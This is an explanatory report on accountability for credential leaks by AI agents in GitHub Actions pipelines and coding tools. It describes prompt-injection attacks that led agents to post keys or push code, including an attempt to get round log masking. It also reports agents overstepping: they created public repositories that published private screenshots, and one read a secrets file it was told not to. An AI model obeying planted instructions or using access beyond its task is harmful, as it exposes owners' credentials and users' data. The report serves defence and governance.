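# Accountability for credential leaks in AI agent pipelines

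## What counts as a credential leak by an AI agent, and what does accountability mean?

Many software teams now let AI agents work inside the automated systems that test, build and release their programs. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands or change other systems. This work requires access, usually through a credential (also called a secret), which is a key, token or password that lets whoever holds it use a system. A credential leaks when it reaches someone its owner didn't intend to have it, or a place where such a person can read it. An agent can leak a credential by posting it in a public comment, writing it to a log that outsiders can open, or sending it to an outside address. Some credentials permit changes to a code repository, which stores a project's source code and the history of every change to it. Anyone who obtains one of these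 credentials can alter software that other people will later install.

### Pipelines, workflows and runners

A software pipeline is the series of automated steps between writing code and releasing it. In a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Chandramouli describes source code passing through build, test, package and deploy stages. GitHub Actions is a pipeline system that is part of GitHub, a platform where developers store and discuss code.

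A workflow is a file in the repository that defines one automated job in a pipeline. It states what triggers the job, what the job runs and what access it has. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that adds a label whenever someone opens a new issue (a bug report or request). Other workflows start when someone proposes a change to the code (a "pull request") or at a set time. The job runs on a "runner", usually a new virtual machine that GitHub creates for each run, though an organisation can supply its own machines. A workflow can also call "actions", reusable add-ons that anyone may publish, which is one way third-party code enters the pipeline.

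A runner may exist for only a few minutes. In that time, according to Microsoft's threat intelligence team, it can hold repository contents, the text of issues and pull requests, GitHub's own access token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing software packages and keys to outside services. Traditional workflows ran fixed scripts, so a team could read the file and know fairly well what would happen to all this. An agent's next action depends on the text it reads, some of it written by strangers. Such agents are already common. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of the resulting weaknesses, covers 1,033 AI-assisted actions and lists sorting issues, reviewing pull requests, modifying code and helping with releases among the agents' tasks.

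### Four terms

Workflow permissions are the access a workflow grants to whatever runs in it. In one of GitHub's examples, the workflow's token can read the code and write issues, so an agent running there could use that token to file a bug report but not to change the program. Permission to change the contents of the repository is called code-push access. GitHub advises teams to grant only the access the job requires, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. It also warns that an add-on can reach the token even when the workflow file doesn't explicitly pass it, so leaving the token out of an add-on's inputs is not enough to protect it.

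Delegated execution means that an agent acts with authority lent by a person or organisation, much as an assistant might pay for lunch with a manager's company card while the restaurant sees only the card. In a pipeline, the lender is often a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems* describes agents acting on behalf of such accounts, with access to repositories and pipelines. It is still unclear how to lend authority safely. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need.

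Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material containing text that it wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the system complies. In a pipeline, a stranger's bug report can carry the same kind of instruction. David C argues that the weakness may never go away entirely, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data.

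Secret persistence means that a credential remains in files, logs, transcripts, memory or version history after the task that needed it has ended. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that workflow logs in pipelines may contain tokens that an agent with access to the logs can read.

### What counts as a leak

Holding a key does not count as a leak, since many agents need one to run. A security flaw is not necessarily a leak either. In April 2026, Microsoft reported to Anthropic that someone could use outside text to make the AI company's Claude Code GitHub Action read the Anthropic key on the runner, which could then reach an outsider. Microsoft demonstrated this in a lab, so it was a vulnerability rather than a leak. Someone has to fix the product in either case, but after a real credential gets out, someone also has to cancel and replace it and find out who used it in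 the meantime.

In other borderline cases, an outsider benefits from a credential that never leaves the runner. Microsoft describes an agent that handled issues for a copy of an open-source documentation project and could propose changes to its files. A stranger's issue led the agent to propose a change containing harmful code. Microsoft believes the person was practising on the copy, and the change would have caused damage only if a maintainer or an automated step had accepted it. The stranger obtained no secret but did use the agent's write access, which is much of what a stolen code-push token would have given. It makes sense to treat such cases alongside leaks, because the same people set the agent's permissions in both.

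A credential can leak without an attacker. For example, an agent that prints a token to a public log while diagnosing a failed build has leaked it, even if nobody saw it.

### The parties

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces a chain from developer to operator to user, then through the agent and its tools to the harmful action, and finds no single link obviously responsible. It adds that attackers can exploit this by designing attacks that spread the blame as widely as possible. For a credential leak in a pipeline, the people and companies involved are these:

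| Party | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model, which affects how readily the model follows planted instructions |
| Tool vendor | Ships the agent software around the model, with its tools, isolation and default settings |
| Hosting platform | Stores the repository, issues its access token and usually supplies the runner |
| Authors of third-party add-ons | Write the reusable components that the workflow calls |
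| Workflow team | Decides what triggers the agent and which tools, secrets and permissions it gets |
| Employing organisation | Employs the workflow team, sets its rules and deadlines, and signs the contracts |
| Attacker, if any | Plants the text that misleads the agent, or uses the credential afterwards |

One company or person can fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and ships Claude Code, so it is both model developer and tool vendor. The flaw that Microsoft reported was in the tool, whose file-reading function ran outside the isolation that protected its command-running function. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May 2026, six days after the report, by changing the software to block access to the sensitive files. A volunteer who maintains a small project alone may be the workflow team, the organisation and the author of an add-on that thousands of other projects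 use.

The labels vary from text to text, and "deployer" is especially confusing because two people who agree that "the deployer is responsible" may mean different companies. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use it for a business that adapts a model for a more specific purpose, which is close to a tool vendor. They point out that the EU's AI Act uses the same word for what they call the user, which in a pipeline would normally be the organisation running the workflow.

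### Four senses of accountability

"Accountable" is at least as ambiguous. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* builds on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated causing an outcome, having duties that come with a role, and being liable in law. It also reports that Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, advises keeping accountability distinct from liability. For her, liability is about punishment and compensating the victim, whereas accountability requires examining what everyone involved did. Applied to a leaked credential, these distinctions give four senses of "accountable": (1) having caused the leak, (2) having had a duty to prevent it, (3) having to explain what happened and repair the damage, and (4) being legally liable, which depends on contract and law.

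Different people can cause a leak, have the duty to prevent it, have to explain and repair it, and owe compensation for it, as an invented case shows. An engineer at a small payroll company sets up an agent to label bug reports and leaves a cloud key that the task doesn't need on the machine that runs it. The engineer then changes jobs. A year later, a stranger's bug report misleads the agent into posting the key in a public comment. The stranger, the agent's behaviour and the engineer's old decision all helped to cause the leak. The workflow team had the duty to prevent it, and perhaps the tool vendor did too, if its default settings let the agent read every key on the machine. The engineer's successor did nothing to cause the leak but now has to explain and repair it, because the successor is the person able to cancel the key and search the records for misuse. The payroll company may owe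 its customers money, because its name is on their contracts.

The agent itself appears only among the causes. Hart also described responsibility as the capacity to understand what the rules require and to control one's conduct accordingly, and people doubt that software has this capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023), describes a proposal by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders to still hold artificial agents accountable, though not responsible, by modifying or deleting them when they behave badly. Deborah Johnson objects that treating software as an independent moral agent draws attention away from the people who build and deploy it. Her objection matters in practice for credential leaks, because deleting the agent leaves the leaked key working.

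### Two answers, and three questions

The NHI Management Group is an industry advisory body on "non-human identities" (the accounts and credentials that programs use). In *Who is accountable when an AI agent in a pipeline leaks credentials*, it states that accountability "sits with the team that designed the workflow permissions" and the controls around them, not with the model. The rival view is that vendors who ship unsafe tools or defaults share the responsibility.

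Sources differ on who should be responsible for an AI agent's actions. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of practitioners, reports that regulators argue responsibility should lie with whoever deployed the agent, not with the model vendor, though the practitioners also describe how hard it is for deployers to oversee every agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, instead addresses its recommendations, which include safe defaults, to developers, vendors and operators. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the agent software as the focus of ultimate responsibility, standing in for the intent of its author, but still leaves the end user with final responsibility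 for having used the chain at all. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) raises the question of whether blame for one harmful action belongs to the agent, the framework developers who gave it unrestricted access or the model provider, and calls the allocation of responsibility a central unresolved challenge.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Reed and colleagues, whose project Microsoft funds, argue that holding one party wholly responsible makes it liable for things it does not know about or control. Yet they would still hold the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible. They write about regulation in fields such as finance and data protection, but their reasoning also applies to software pipelines. Responsibility should follow what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The current Stanford entry gives a similar basis in moral philosophy, where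 most accounts require some control over the outcome, some knowledge of the possible consequences and the freedom to act differently. That last condition is a reason to list the employing organisation separately from the workflow team. An engineer ordered to connect an agent by Friday, with no time for a security review, has less freedom than the manager who gave the order.

Determining accountability for a leak means asking who could have prevented it, who knew or should have known of the risk, and who could repair it.

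What a company could have known about a risk changes over time. Prompt injection has had a name since 2022, and by 2026 a company that connected an agent to public bug reports could hardly claim not to know the general danger. A workflow team using Claude Code in early 2026 could have known that strangers' text might mislead the agent, but probably not about the specific defect, which was that the file-reading function lacked the protection around the command-running one. The team still had some control over prevention, because it chose whether people without write access could trigger the agent. Only Anthropic could correct its official release, but a team whose key had already leaked would still have had to replace it.

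## How does a workflow give an agent the power to leak keys and push code?

What an agent in a pipeline can leak or change depends on which event starts its workflow, who can trigger that event, which credentials are on the runner, which tools the agent has, and where its output goes. A choice about one of these that looks harmless on its own can become dangerous in combination with another.

In a hypothetical case, the maintainers of a public code library get more bug reports than they can sort, so they set up an agent on GitHub Actions to read and label every new issue. The runner holds a key for the model's API (the paid service the workflow uses to reach the language model), a repository token with write access to the code, and a token for publishing new versions of the library. The agent can post comments, write to the job's log and make web requests. Labelling requires only the model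 key and a much weaker repository token. The publishing token is there because the maintainers copied the job from their release workflow and never removed the token.

### Who can start the agent

GitHub's `issues` event starts this job. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in a public repository, so a stranger can start the agent and write the text it reads. The run can still receive the repository's secrets, because the workflow file belongs to the project and the stranger can't edit it.

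GitHub is usually much stricter when strangers propose changes to the code. Someone without write access works on a fork, their own copy of the repository, and then opens a pull request. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the ordinary `pull_request` event runs the version of the workflow file in the proposed change. A stranger could therefore rewrite the workflow to leak any secrets it receives, so GitHub gives these runs a read-only token and no other secrets.

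A similar event, `pull_request_target`, takes the workflow file from the project's own main branch instead. Since none of the stranger's code runs by default, GitHub considers it safe to supply secrets and a token with write access. The event is useful for tasks such as labelling outsiders' pull requests, but it becomes dangerous if the workflow fetches the stranger's code and runs it. In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, a post for the Python Software Foundation, Fiedler and Larson (2026) say that the maintainers caught out by such triggers weren't careless, because the unsafe version differs from the safe one by only one line.

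| Event | Who can cause it in a public repository | What the run can receive |
|---|---|---|
| `push` (new code on a branch) | People with write access | Secrets and a token that can write |
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone with an account | A read-only token, no secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone with an account | Secrets and a token that can write |
| `issues` (such as a new issue) | Anyone with an account | Secrets and a token that can write |
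| `issue_comment` (a comment on an issue or pull request) | Anyone with an account | Secrets and a token that can write |

The last column shows the most that a run can receive. The workflow file still has to name each secret the run needs, and it can reduce the token's permissions. The labelling agent can reach the publishing token only because a line in the file makes it available to the run.

GitHub's case for `pull_request_target` concerns which code runs, and it is weaker when the workflow includes an agent. A stranger can mislead an agent with text alone, so the agent may do harm even if the workflow never runs the stranger's code. The same is true of workflows triggered by issues and comments.

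Recent changes at GitHub mostly don't fix this problem. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block the `pull_request_target` event from 2 December 2026 unless their owners explicitly allow it. The default rule doesn't apply to `issues`, so the labelling agent would still run. An earlier protection stops GitHub's standard download step from fetching a fork's code in `pull_request_target` workflows, but GitHub (2026) noted that it doesn't cover other events, such as comments.

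Private repositories once could not run workflows on pull requests from forks, because an outsider might gain extra access. GitHub (2021) introduced options to allow these runs. According to RunsOn, a company that supplies runners, an administrator can now choose to send them secrets and tokens with write access. That removes the protection described above, although only people who can already see a private repository can fork it.

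### The agent software's own check

Some agent software also checks who started the job. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, found that Anthropic's Claude Code action and OpenAI's Codex action run by default only for people or bots with write access. Google's Gemini action and several others left the check to whoever wrote the workflow. Wiz calls this a design choice but says it moves responsibility onto users who may not understand the consequences.

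*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* examined 1,033 add-ons and found an explicit control over who may call them in only 21. That figure probably overstates the gap, since 301 of the add-ons do not use a language model and only 160 are agents that can act on their own. But even if all 21 controls belonged to those 160 agents, about seven in eight of the agents would lack such a control.

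Many bug reports come from people without write access, and a labelling agent that ignored those reports would be of little use to maintainers. Maintainers therefore have an ordinary reason to switch off the default check, and both the Anthropic and OpenAI products have a setting for this. The study's main example, adapted from an issue-labelling workflow in OpenAI's `codex` repository, switches the check off for everyone.

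### Nine ways out

A running agent can leak any of its credentials through any of its channels, so the labelling agent, with three credentials and three channels, has nine leak paths. The consequences depend mostly on which credential leaks.

| Credential on the runner | What its holder can do | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Use the model at the maintainers' expense | Until it expires or someone cancels it |
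| Repository token | Change the library's code | About as long as the job runs |
| Package-publishing token | Release a new version to the library's users | Until it expires or someone cancels it |

How a credential leaks affects who finds out. A comment containing a key is public, but the maintainers may notice it. Outsiders can also read a public repository's logs, which maintainers may have no reason to open unless a job fails. A web request can send a credential to a stranger's server and leave nothing visible on the issue page.

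*GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in pipelines, uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The labelling agent has all three. It can't do its job without the first two, because it needs a key to reach the model and has to read strangers' issues.

A stranger can also do harm through the agent's answer, even if the agent has no tools. In the OpenAI workflow, the agent only proposes labels, and a separate job with its own access applies them. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* points out that a stranger who influences the answer also influences the later job. The harm depends on what that job does with the answer. A wrong label is a nuisance, but if the job runs the answer as a command, the stranger could use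 all of the job's access.

The count of nine is also right only if the maintainers know which credentials are on the runner. Wiz found that some are not in the list of secrets. When a workflow logs in to a cloud service, the login step often writes a credential to a file on the runner, where later steps can use it. Wiz lists common add-ons that do this for Google Cloud, Amazon AWS, Microsoft Azure and Docker (a system for packaging software). It says these files often give access to a company's infrastructure, which makes them more valuable than a typical API key.

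Wiz tested this risk on a basic workflow that sorted issues. The workflow reached Gemini through a Google Cloud account instead of a simple API key, so the login step left a credential file on the runner. An issue that looked like a routine housekeeping request led the agent to print the file's contents in the log, even though it refused another part of the request. According to Wiz, models have learned to be careful with values labelled as secrets but may not recognise a credential in an ordinary-looking file. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the file is on the runner whichever model the team chooses, and in the labelling example it would raise the number of leak paths from nine to twelve.

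### From a token to changed code

A stranger may be able to change the library's code without stealing the repository token, because the agent can use the token to commit a change while the job is running. In Wiz's comparison of default capabilities, the Claude Code and Gemini actions could push code, OpenAI's had limited ability to do so, and GitHub's AI Inference could not.

If the token leaks instead, the thief has little time to use it. The security researcher adnanthekhan, in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, describes it as short-lived and limited by GitHub to a single job. A token posted in a comment as the job finishes may be useless by the time anyone reads it, but a web request can send it to the thief immediately.

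A thief can wait before using a longer-lived token, as happened in 2026 with Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner. Trent (2026), in *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*, recounts that in February attackers stole a service account's token through a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow, which did not run an AI agent. Aqua did not fully replace its credentials. On 19 March the attackers attached malicious code to most of the version labels of two Trivy add-ons, and other projects' pipelines that relied on those labels ran the code the next time they started.

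An attacker who can push code can also publish a release without holding a publishing token. Fiedler and Larson describe an April 2026 attack on the Python package elementary-data that also exploited an ordinary workflow. The workflow treated comment text as part of a command, so commands in a single comment from the attacker ran with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used that token to add a malicious file and mark a new release. The project's own release pipeline then published the result to PyPI, the public index Python users install packages from. In the labelling example, removing the publishing token would not be enough to protect the library's users if a push to the repository could start a release.

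An agent that can change workflow files may gain access to more credentials, because it can write a new workflow that references secrets its own job never received. In 2025 adnanthekhan showed that outside text could lead GitHub's Copilot agent to add such a workflow. GitHub has since blocked this method.

Workflows also share a cache of stored files to save time. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* cites the security company Snyk's analysis of a case known as Clinejection, in which a GitHub issue misled an agent and the attack then spread to a release workflow through a tampered cache. This made it possible to publish a package without authorisation. A team that checked only the agent's own permissions could miss this route, because the damage happens in another workflow with different credentials.

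### PromptPwnd and Google's repository

In the public repository of Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, Google ran a workflow much like the labelling example. Aikido Security, which sells tools for finding such flaws, included it in a study published in December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*. The title is Aikido's name for the general pattern, in which a workflow puts outsiders' text into the prompt of an agent that has the credentials and tools to act on it.

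Google's agent for sorting new issues had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a repository token that could edit issues and pull requests. Its few tools let it print text and view, comment on and edit issues. Aikido copied the repository privately, replaced the real credentials with test ones, and submitted an issue containing planted instructions. The agent followed them and put the Gemini key and the repository token in the issue's text, which anyone could have read in the real repository. Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report.

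Limiting the agent to a few tools did not prevent the leak, because the agent could publish a key by editing an issue. Google's workflow also used a familiar defence, passing the issue's text in as a variable so that the computer would not run it as a command. This did not stop the agent from reading the text and treating it as instructions.

Daelman reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same pattern in their workflows, but doesn't name them or say how many repositories Aikido searched, so the number doesn't show how common the problem is. Daelman also says little about how Aikido found the workflows, though Aikido did publish rules for detecting the pattern with Opengrep, an open-source code scanner. A workflow that matches these rules is risky, but nothing has necessarily been stolen through it. Daelman says that only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable.

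Underhill (2025), in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*, notes that PromptPwnd has no specific CVE, the public identifier that scanners use to flag a software vulnerability. A CVE normally refers to a flaw in a particular product, but PromptPwnd is a mistake that many teams can make in their own workflow files, so no single vendor's update will fix it everywhere.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* examined 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Its scanner flagged 519 possible weaknesses, and the researchers confirmed that an outsider or a contributor with few privileges could exploit 496 of them. If each were in a different workflow, just under 4% of the workflows would be affected. The researchers prioritized reporting 187 that were previously unknown, and had received 26 replies from maintainers by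 the time they wrote. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. Many of the other projects may still be running the vulnerable workflow.

Real attempts to attack agents are much rarer than weak workflows. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. This is probably an undercount, because the search covered only hidden text. More than half of the attacks targeted agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review changes or run pipelines. One in five named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, which suggests to Nakibly and Babo that the attacker had read the project's workflow first.

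One of these attempts appeared in Google's Gemini CLI repository in July 2026, about seven months after Aikido's report. It looked like an ordinary bug report to a maintainer, but it contained hidden instructions for the agent that checks for duplicate issues to copy the repository token to a place where a later step might reveal it. The instructions were also meant to get around GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs. An open workflow is therefore a practical risk for maintainers, even if most will never receive an issue like this one.

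### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also take any of the nine paths by accident. Suppose the labelling agent starts failing and a maintainer turns on detailed logging to find out why. Wiz warns that in this mode the Claude Code action's log can include the full result of every step. If the agent opens a file that contains a credential, the contents go into the log before the model can recognise them as sensitive. Even if the model never repeats the key, outsiders can already read it in the log.

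*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow in September 2026, describes the largest documented case of agents publishing private material without an attacker's involvement. It identified more than 13,000 internal screenshots that developers at over 300 organisations had exposed across more than 900 GitHub repositories. Glow advises affected companies to replace any credentials legible in them. Many of the agents ran on employees' laptops rather than in pipelines.

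Developers asked their agents to change how a program looked and attach before-and-after screenshots for reviewers. GitHub's official image upload worked only in a web browser, while the agents worked from a command line. Some agents got around this by creating a public repository and putting the images there. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to a billing screen, and the agent published screenshots showing a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

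Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, on a private test version of the game Minesweeper. In its written reasoning, the agent correctly noted that reviewers wouldn't be able to see images stored in the private repository. It also took into account that the repository was supposed to contain only the game's one file, so it concluded that the images had to go elsewhere and created a public repository for them. In the passage Glow quotes, the agent never considered whether the images were suitable to make public.

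It is unclear how many of the 13,000 images agents published on their own initiative. In about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow says that at several large organisations the agent found the tool itself, so developers elsewhere may have chosen it. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the public workaround as a standard procedure within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that Glow did not name the organisations, which makes its count hard to check.

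The case bears on credential leaks because the agents were using employees' access. An employee's GitHub login normally allows its holder to create public repositories, so an agent using that login can create them too. The developers had asked for screenshots that their colleagues could see, not for a public repository, but the access they gave the agents allowed one. In 93% of the cases Glow found, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, outside the company's GitHub organisation, where a security team would be less likely to look.

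The labelling agent has the same kind of borrowed authority. For example, it might post an error report containing the publishing token to a public text-sharing site because the report is too long for a comment. Its instructions would have mentioned only labels, but the maintainers had also given it the token and permission to make web requests.

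## Where do secrets remain after the agent has finished?

Suppose an engineer at a payroll company asks Claude Code why a test database has stopped accepting new records. The agent finds the database password in a configuration file, writes it into a command that connects to the database, and runs the command with the engineer's approval. Once the database is working again, the password is still valid, and copies of it remain in places the engineer may never look.

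The risk from these copies depends on how long the credential stays valid. GitHub revokes its Copilot coding agent's token when the session ends, so a leftover copy is useless. A database password usually stays valid until someone changes it, which may not happen for years.

### The approval file

Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command on a developer's machine. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the approval as an "allow rule" in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a settings file in the project's folder, according to Anthropic's documentation. The rule is sometimes a general pattern, but TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords* (2026) reports that it is often the full command, word for word. In the engineer's case, the file would then contain the database password in plain text.

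Claude Code needs some record of what the engineer approved, but the record doesn't have to include the password. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) recommends commands that refer to a password by name and let the computer fill it in, so the saved rule contains only the name. Developers can also approve a pattern that covers many similar commands. This keeps the secret out of the file but lets the agent do more without asking. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these files from GitHub and found that many developers had already given Claude Code extensive rights to download material from the web and to read, write and delete files.

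Saved commands pile up over months of work. *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026) describes how a developer found all 37 during a routine cleanup of a Claude Code settings file. Apiiro, a security company, studied the approval files in November 2026. Cornelißen reports that it found secrets in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

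A better model would not solve this, because the software around the model writes the file. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Anthropic's recent Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 models, according to a Japanese news report, IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, Claude Code was the only one it confirmed to write complete approved commands into a project file by default.

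### From a laptop to a public repository

The password has not leaked as long as the file stays on the engineer's laptop, although malicious software there could read it. Anthropic intends the file to stay on the laptop. According to its documentation, when Claude Code first writes the file inside a git repository, it adds the file to the developer's "global git excludes", a personal list of files to leave out when git records a project's versions.

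The list is stored on the developer's machine and isn't copied with the project. Cornelißen describes three situations in which it fails. The folder may become a repository only after Claude Code has written the file, or someone may copy the project to a computer that lacks the entry. Someone may also have already committed the file (recorded it in the repository), in which case git keeps tracking it even if it is on the list. Each new approval then goes into a tracked file without the developer being notified. An entry in the project's own `.gitignore` file would protect every new copy of the project, but Claude Code doesn't add one.

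The agent often takes part in committing Claude Code's settings file. IT Post reports that Apiiro traced the file's history in 1,105 repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit naming Claude as co-author had changed it. Cornelißen adds that Claude Code's instructions for making commits warn against including `.env` and `credentials.json`, two files that commonly hold secrets, but don't mention the settings file.

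A database password committed to a repository can also enter a pipeline. Any workflow that downloads the repository copies the file containing it onto the runner, where an agent can read it. This can happen even if the workflow team gave the agent no database access, and checking the secrets named in the workflow file wouldn't reveal the problem.

### What Apiiro counted

Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the approval file. About one in 93 contained a secret. Published totals for the number of secrets differ. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 in these files and another 1,160 elsewhere, for a total of 2,282. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) gives 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories.

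IT Post's more detailed figures explain the gap. The number 1,122 refers to files, and those files contained 1,379 secrets. Adding the 1,160 secrets found elsewhere gives a total of 2,539.

| Where Apiiro found the secrets | Number |
|---|---|
| Current copies of the approval file | 1,379 |
| Older versions of the approval file only | 734 |
| Shared settings files, chat transcripts and other places (by subtraction) | 426 |
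| Total | 2,539 |

Teams commit separate, shared settings files on purpose, so that everyone on a project gets the same permissions. Apiiro found secrets in 298 of these files.

In the current approval files, Apiiro counted 636 keys that matched a known provider's format and 743 passwords or tokens that appeared with the address of a publicly reachable machine. It did not test any of them, and some may have stopped working long ago, though one organisation it contacted confirmed that its key was still valid. Apiiro sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its search could not cover private repositories, where a colleague or contractor might find a password they were never meant to have.

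Database passwords like the engineer's were the largest group, with 379. One belonged to the owner account of a medical-records app's database. Another 42 secrets were tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm, which host code or packages.

These leaks are a small part of a much larger problem. The security company GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets exposed on public GitHub in 2025, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). In most of the approval-file cases, unlike in an ordinary leak, a vendor's product wrote the secret into the file, which matters for accountability.

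### The model's context

The model works from its context, which is the text available to it during a session, including the files it has read and the output of its commands. The engineer's password was in the context before the agent proposed the command. If the model runs on a company's servers, as Claude does, the agent software sends the context there.

Developers sometimes share the secret themselves. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* gives the example of someone who pastes a failing request into the chat, including the key, to ask what went wrong. Others have tried to keep secrets from the agent. eve.gd's *Claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a colleague whose written instructions told Claude not to read a file of secrets. Claude read it anyway, and its contents went to Anthropic's servers. A written instruction works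 only if the model follows it, but Anthropic's documentation also describes a settings rule that stops Claude Code from reading such files.

Neither kind of rule helps if the software sends files without a request from the model. Sonar describes a case in which a researcher planted a test key and a database password in a project, and xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, uploaded the entire repository to cloud storage with both in readable form. The vendor could have prevented the upload, but a developer would have had to inspect the network traffic to discover it.

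Third-party add-ons bring further secrets into the context. One kind, a "skill", combines written instructions with code for a particular task, such as collecting data from websites. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP. They searched the instructions and code for risky handling of credentials and found 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated environment, using traceable fake credentials, three times on its normal task and three times on material that contained planted instructions. Three of the researchers compared what each of the 1,427 skills that showed suspicious behaviour did with its description, and cleared 907.

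The remaining 520 skills had 1,708 issues between them. The researchers judged 83 of the skills malicious and put the other 437 down to their developers' negligence. Those 437 accounted for 1,371 issues, of which 1,007, or 73.5%, came from exposed output, mostly debugging lines that print sensitive values. (The share is 59% if the malicious skills' issues are included.)

Programmers add lines that print values to see what their code is doing, and often forget to remove them. On an ordinary computer, the value appears on the programmer's screen. An agent's software captures this output and adds it to the model's context, because the model uses it to determine whether the command worked. A printed access token is then available to anyone who can get the model to repeat it.

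Chen and colleagues count a credential as leaked once it reaches any channel that the skill neither declares nor needs. By that standard, a user's own token in their own session is a leak even if no outsider sees it. The 73.5% is therefore a better measure of how secrets get into the context than of how often anyone steals them. Skill developers could remove the debugging lines one by one. The researchers also want agent software to filter recognisable credentials out of the output, which would protect users of every skill at once.

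### Logs, transcripts and memory

The agent software may save the session after the model has finished. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code keeps session history in the developer's home folder, so the engineer's laptop probably has a second copy of the password in a chat transcript. Some projects also store transcripts in the repository, where Apiiro found more secrets.

If the same command runs in a pipeline, a copy can remain in the job's log after the runner is gone. Sessions on a vendor's machines also leave records. Anthropic reclaims the machines behind its cloud sessions after a period of inactivity, but it logs all operations in those sessions for auditing. Such records help investigators after a leak, so a vendor can't just delete them all, but it could remove recognisable credentials from the records before saving them.

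A secret can also end up somewhere that nobody connects with the task. Anthropic has said that an agent uploaded a company engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, which it attributes to the model being overeager. One skill in Chen and colleagues' sample wrote a private software-signing key to a temporary folder that other programs on the machine could usually read.

An agent rereads its memory, unlike its logs. Many coding agents start each session by reading an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md`, that describes the project and its conventions. Radware's *The New .env* reports that these files increasingly contain working keys, often in notes about how to fix an invalid-key error. If the engineer asks the agent to remember how to reach the test database, the password could enter the context of every later session, even unrelated ones. It would also reach the agent of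 any colleague who shares the file.

### Version history, packages and copies

Deleting the approval file from a repository leaves the password in the earlier versions that git keeps. In 509 repositories, Apiiro found 734 secrets that no longer appeared in the current file. Where the file was still there, a median of 217 days had passed since someone first committed it with a secret, and in 118 repositories more than a year had passed.

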